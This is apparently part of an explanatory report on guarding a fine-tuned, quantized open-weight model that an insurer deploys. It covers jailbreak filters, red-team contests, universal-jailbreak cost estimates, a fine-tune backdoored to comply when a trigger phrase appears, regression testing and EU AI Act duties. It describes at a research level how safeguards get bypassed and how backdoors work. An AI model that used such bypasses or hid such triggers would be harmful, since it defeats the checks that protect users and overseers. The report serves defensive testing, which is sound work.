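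The researchers also had different interests. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which makes the filter they tested, while Mehrotra and colleagues were presenting a new attack. To settle the disagreement, someone independent would need to run the same adaptive attack against both filters, with each set to block the same share of harmless requests.

The 0% result is still encouraging for the insurer in one respect, because the filter worked equally well in front of the original, fine-tuned and quantized models. We would expect this if changes to a model's weights leave a separate filter intact. But the result can't show whether the filter's miss rate rises when the model becomes weaker, because there were no misses to compare.

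### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published much more about how well its own filters work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with one classifier on the input and another on the output. The design is named after its "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and block. For example, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

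A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category on the list. The developers then translate these examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and repeat the process. The list of permitted content is as important as the list of forbidden content, because without it the classifiers would block too many harmless questions.

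After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if this probability exceeds a threshold. The user therefore doesn't have to wait for a check at the end.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 183 active participants found one in an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more. A software error made one report look like a success by sending participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

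The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic tested an improved version on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, with these results:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Additional refusals in ordinary use | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Additional computation | – | 23.7% |

About 5% of the prompts that got past the model also got past the classifiers (4.4% divided by 86%), which matches the better row of the worked example. The insurer needs the same figure for its own filter. The increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was too small to distinguish from chance.

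But persistent people did better than that fixed set of 10,000 prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved system for a week. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in the first five days. By the end, four people had succeeded, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

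Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the classifiers when someone found a weakness.

### A cheaper successor

The first design judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the prompt. This increased the filter's compute use by 50%. To reduce it, they added a classifier that needs less compute, which checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. This first check can raise many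 false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

OpenAI's filter for biology also has two stages, but the first, which uses less compute, only detects whether a conversation concerns biology, whereas the first stage of Anthropic's filter is meant to detect jailbreaks.

In the final version, an activation probe performs the low-compute check. A probe for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer. It also gives the most weight to the places where the harm scores are highest, so that the probe doesn't learn to flag the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

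If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier checks it and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a separate classifier works well because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agreed less on how to rank jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than two classifiers together, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same data on which they tested it, which would inflate the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

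The comparison is good evidence that defensive layers help most when they fail for different reasons. It doesn't show how a probe would perform after a change to the model, because Cunningham and colleagues trained each probe on the model it guarded.

They paid people to attack all four designs. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

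| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost, since the final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. It is less certain that the design is more secure, because so few vulnerabilities were found. If it were no more secure than the original, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with the original's 13 in 695,000, which is stronger evidence of improvement. But the prizes, the questions and the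 guarded models weren't the same in every test.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. That figure comes from a comparison with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the original design in the newer paper's own table. The two-stage design without a probe refused fewer requests than the final design.

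The two-stage design also shows why withstanding a jailbreaking contest doesn't prove that a defense is secure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in its conference abstract that no attack on this design got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. According to a footnote in the full paper, experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of testing.

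### Independent tests of hosted models

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of four hosted models, all attacked with the same automated toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $58 and $278 to break. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

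FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and recommends that developers extend their defences to cover combinations of common attacks. The test attacked each system as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the protection came from filters and how much from refusal training. The estimates also assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

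The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies more on expert attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours, probably for the same comparison. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate engineering, not to more intelligent models.

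The protection is also uneven within a single model. Davies gives an example in which his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, because companies had concentrated their defences on a narrow set of requests. The insurer's customers are more likely to ask for help with a false claim than with a weapon. If its provider's filters cover only weapons, the main obstacle to fraud requests is the model's refusal training, which the insurer's changes may have weakened. The insurer would need a filter with rules about fraud.

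More recent results also show that strong defences can be broken. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's red team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol two months later, but its toolkit recombined known attacks, while experts can invent new ones. Getting some hacking advice is also easier than finding a universal jailbreak. Staged attacks on layered systems have succeeded too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

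On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Hosted models and open weights

All these layers depend on who runs the model. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can send every prompt and answer through filters that users can't turn off. If it also offers fine-tuning, it can put the same filters around the versions its customers train. It can also monitor and close accounts, and update a classifier the day someone finds a way past it.

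Someone who downloads a model's weights can run them with any software they choose, without an account that the developer could monitor. They can leave out any filter the developer publishes, even an activation probe. Although the probe uses the model's internal activations, its parameters are separate from the model's, and it blocks nothing unless the surrounding software acts on its score.

In Davies's summary of AISI's tests, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Missing filters may explain much of that gap, though differences in refusal training could also contribute. Filters on hosted models can also push attackers to other models. FAR.AI makes this point about hosted models, and it applies at least as strongly to open-weight models, where attackers can make unlimited attempts unobserved.

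The insurer is in between, because it runs open weights that it downloaded and altered, but its customers can reach them only through its website. A filter on the insurer's server therefore protects the assistant from those customers, just as the commercial filter protected the open models in Kumar and colleagues' tests. That filter ran on Enkrypt AI's own servers, so an insurer using it would have to decide what the assistant does when the connection fails. If the assistant keeps answering unfiltered, an ordinary outage removes the only layer that every attack has to pass.

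The filter doesn't help if an employee copies the altered weights or the insurer publishes them, because it is separate from the weights. Protection against those risks has to be part of the model. When Murphy and colleagues reviewed methods of tamper resistance in 2025, none had proved robust. Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this approach was effective and selective in a test on open-weight protein models, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

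## Testing and controlling the configuration that is deployed

The developer of the insurer's model tested only the weights it published, and the software firm knew only about its own fine-tuning. Only the insurer knows the whole configuration, so it is in the best position to test it.

### Why the developer's result doesn't carry over

A safety result for the original model would be more useful if we could calculate how far a given change can shift the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that they knew of no way to calculate in advance an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model. They doubted that such a technique would appear soon.

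The amount of fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's safety. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two collections of questions, once with the supplied answers and once with answers the model itself had written. Training on the model's own answers harmed its safety far less, and with one of the collections, a single pass through those answers made the model slightly safer. The questions and the training method were the same in both cases, so a firm that knew only those couldn't have predicted the result.

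Even a complete description of the training isn't enough to predict the outcome, which also varies with the random seed. A test result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested. If the software firm repeats the same fine-tuning next year, the insurer still needs a new test.

### What a regression test should contain

Programmers run a regression test after changing a program, to check that everything that used to work still does. For the insurer, this means testing the final configuration and the developer's published model with the same requests, the same judge and the same number of tries. The comparison should always be with the published model. If the insurer compared each version only with the one before, a series of small losses could all pass. The test needs at least five parts:

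- direct requests, including the kinds of harm that customers are likely to ask about, such as insurance fraud;
- a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, the same for both models;
- a new automated search against each model, with the same budget;
- repeated tries at each request, with the decoding settings that customers will get;
- harmless requests, to check that the assistant still answers them and still does its job.

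The last part also affects how far the insurer can trust the others. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models can answer safety prompts incoherently, and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. The researchers also reached different conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning depending on which test set and judge they used. They recommend fine-tuning for a specific ability and measuring both that ability and safety. The insurer could first discard any version that handles claims badly, then test the safety of the rest and have people read a sample of the answers.

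It also helps to measure how bad the harmful answers are, because a count of refusals does not show this. When Fraser and colleagues scored answers to requests for hate speech, fine-tuning had made Mistral-7B's answers more toxic on average. The small Llama model complied more often as training went on, but its answers became only slightly more toxic.

The insurer should run the jailbreak tests first with the filter off and then with it on. The first run shows how much the model's own refusals have weakened, and it produces harmful answers that can be used to measure how often the filter misses. The second run measures what an attacker could get, provided the search for jailbreak prompts can adapt to the filter.

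Finally, the insurer has to decide what counts as passing. It is safer to set a limit on the increase in compliance, such as five percentage points, and require the whole margin of error to fall below it. Accepting any version without a statistically significant increase would reward small tests, which rarely find one. If both models comply with about 10% of requests, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points with 50 requests and 3.4 points with 600. With 50 requests, even an unchanged model would usually fail, and the insurer would have to run a larger test.

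### A thousand combinations

Suppose the insurer hasn't yet chosen its configuration. It has five fine-tuned versions, four precisions, three decoding settings and three steering settings, and it wants to try six attacks on each configuration. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 6, or 1,080, pairs of configuration and attack. With 300 requests per pair and ten tries at each request, a judge would have to read 3.24 million answers.

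Software testers deal with this problem by covering every pair of values instead of every complete combination. Each test uses one value of every factor, so with five factors it covers ten pairs at once. There are 30 ways to pair a fine-tuned version with an attack, and one test can include only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 30 tests. In this case it is possible to arrange exactly 30 tests that cover every other pair too. Such an arrangement is called a covering array. The same reasoning gives the minimum for larger groups:

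| What the tests cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 30 |
| Every group of three | 120 |
| Every group of four | 360 |
| Every combination | 1,080 |

A company that has already chosen one configuration needs far fewer tests. It can run six attacks on that configuration and six on the published model, for a total of twelve.

### How many factors cause a failure?

Covering pairs makes sense only if most failures depend on one or two factors. The best evidence that they do comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) brought together studies that counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each known failure.

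In a study of 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 of the 342 recalls that involved software had enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the faults in those 109, and the most complex fault needed four conditions to trigger it. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where it found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others.

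NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering all groups of four to six values. For the insurer, covering all groups of four would mean testing at least a third of all combinations, so the advice saves much less work here than for a program with 20 inputs. Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

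There are also reasons to doubt that the pattern holds for language models. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to factors with a few discrete values and to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Steering strength and temperature are continuous, and an automated jailbreak search is a sequence in which each prompt depends on the last reply.

Many software bugs appear whenever the right conditions hold, so one test of each pair of conditions can reveal them. An attack's success rate on a language model can instead rise a little with each change. Suppose an attack succeeds 1.8% of the time on the original model, and each of four changes adds 1.0 to the log-odds. Any two changes together raise the rate to 12%, but all four raise it to 50%. The 30 tests combine all the factors, but they include at most 30 of the 180 possible configurations, so they have at most a one-in-six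 chance of including the worst one.

Covering a pair once also doesn't show whether that pair compounds. A regression with the separate effects and all the pairwise interactions would have 116 terms, far too many to estimate from 30 tests. If the effects added up in log-odds, 17 terms would be enough. The insurer could fit that simpler model to the 30 results and then test the combinations it predicts are most dangerous. The predictions may be wrong, since many of the combinations in earlier experiments didn't add up in log-odds, but using them to choose the next test is better than choosing at random.

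Testing pairs of factors covers some of the worst cases, such as a fine-tune matched to a particular prompt, or a tampered adapter that misbehaves only on a compressed model. The tests will catch the fine-tune only if they happen to include the matching prompt.

### Which changes call for a new test

Somebody will want to change the assistant after it goes online. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes how a minor change to one system can disrupt others. In a hypothetical hospital, one AI system estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms. A routine update makes the first system more accurate but changes what its scores mean, so the second system may work worse even though nobody has changed it. The insurer's output filter similarly depends on how the assistant writes.

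Schnurr suggests that regulators classify changes by where they occur, including the model, the surrounding system and the safeguards. The insurer could use a similar list to decide what to test again:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, adapter or precision | Everything |
| Steering vector, strength or position | Everything |
| System prompt, decoding settings or output format | All attacks, with the filter off and on |
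| Software that runs the model | A fixed set of prompts; everything if the answers differ |
| Filter, its rules or its threshold | The filter on stored answers, then a new search against the whole system |

The second row follows the advice of the researchers who studied steering externalities, who want operators to test steered models before using them.

Testing everything after each small adjustment would be expensive. European law on high-risk systems doesn't count a change as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and assessed it beforehand. The insurer could likewise test several temperatures at the start and then let its programmers choose any value between them. This is reasonable for settings with gradual effects, but it would be a mistake for numerical precision, because a model can be safe at 8 bits and 2 bits but have a fault that appears at 4 bits.

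### Records and signatures

To choose the right model for comparison, the insurer has to know which model its own was built from, and records of this are often poor. Kumar and colleagues listed Meta's instruct model as the parent of fine-tuned models that their makers had built from the base model. Fraser and colleagues describe their two starting models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the versions without "Instruct" in their names. If they used those versions, their results are weaker evidence about the loss of safety training than they appear to be.

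Han and Takahashi had to search about 2,700 derivatives of four small models to choose which to examine. They used a language model to check whether each model card documented the task, the training method, the data and safety. A useful record would cover those four topics and also list the exact parent file, the precision and rounding method, any adapters or steering vectors, and the tests that the resulting model passed.

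Large developers have promised to keep records for their own models. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to update their documentation when they release a new version of the same model.

A digital signature can tie such a record to the right file. The publisher computes a hash, a short number that in practice changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. This would stop someone from swapping the insurer's adapter for a malicious copy, but it wouldn't show that the adapter was safe, because an attacker can also sign a model they have tampered with.

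Quantization also produces a new file, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover. The insurer therefore needs to sign its own list of the hashes of every part of the tested configuration, the decoding settings and the filter version. Its server could check its configuration against the list at startup and refuse to run anything else.

### Checks by fine-tuning services

A company that offers fine-tuning can run a regression test on each customer's model before making it available. Screening the training data isn't a substitute, because the filters that Gong and colleagues tested missed enough harmful examples to weaken the model's refusals, and harmless data can weaken them too.

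The hardest model to test is one trained to comply with harmful requests only when they include a particular phrase, like the model Qi and colleagues made. An outside tester would have to guess the phrase, but a fine-tuning service has the training data. It could look for passages that recur in the customer's prompts, add them to harmful test requests and see whether the model refuses less often. An attacker might respond by varying the wording, so the service would still need to monitor accounts afterwards.

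### Who is responsible for a modified model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission interprets the Act to mean that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

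If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 operations for models that pose systemic risk (a category meant for the most advanced models) and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A modifier who becomes a provider usually has to document only the modification. If the model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

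Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than the threshold. For a model of a given size, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the developer trained the insurer's model on 15 trillion tokens, the software firm would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Ten thousand conversations of a thousand tokens each contain only 10 million tokens, 500,000 times fewer than needed. Yet Fraser and colleagues made models substantially less safe with fewer than 15,000 examples.

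Quantization and steering fit the compute test even less well. Pacchiardi and colleagues list cost, computation and data as possible measures of how much someone has altered a model, and mark all three as inapplicable to quantization. They class steering and changes to sampling as techniques that don't modify the underlying model. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position, but under any interpretation these changes use almost no training computation.

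The threshold is only indicative, so a change that uses little compute could in principle still make someone a provider. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) write in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the EU's AI Office, which supervises these rules, has acknowledged that the threshold may miss low-compute changes that alter a model's risks. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed a third of the original computation. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

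Loss of refusal would be hard to fit into the broader test in any case. A model that has stopped refusing may have the same abilities as before, and a small open model isn't normally in the systemic-risk category. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring change as the sum of the differences between the two models' capability scores:

distance = Σ |original score − modified score|

This has the advantage that small changes in the same direction add up. But a model that had lost only its refusals would score close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They leave adding tendencies to the measure for future work.

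The insurer is therefore unlikely to become the provider of its altered model, and no one appears to have a specific duty under the rules for general-purpose models to test whether that version still refuses harmful requests. The Commission expects that few of those who modify models will count as providers at present, and says it may change its approach as the technology develops. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, but CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office mainly relies on technical discussions with companies.

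Different rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Anyone who substantially modifies one becomes its provider and must have it assessed again. A modification is substantial if it was unforeseen and either affects the system's compliance with safety requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition has no compute threshold, so even a change that takes little compute could qualify. Schnurr reported in June 2026 that EU legislators had agreed to delay these rules until late 2027 or 2028.

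Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach for companies that are unsure whether they count as model providers, which is to document every modification in case a provider's duties apply. One firm that built chatbots on GPT-4 concluded that it wasn't a model provider, because it had changed only the prompts and the documents the model could consult, but it kept technical records anyway. The insurer would need much the same records for its regression tests, so this approach would add little work.
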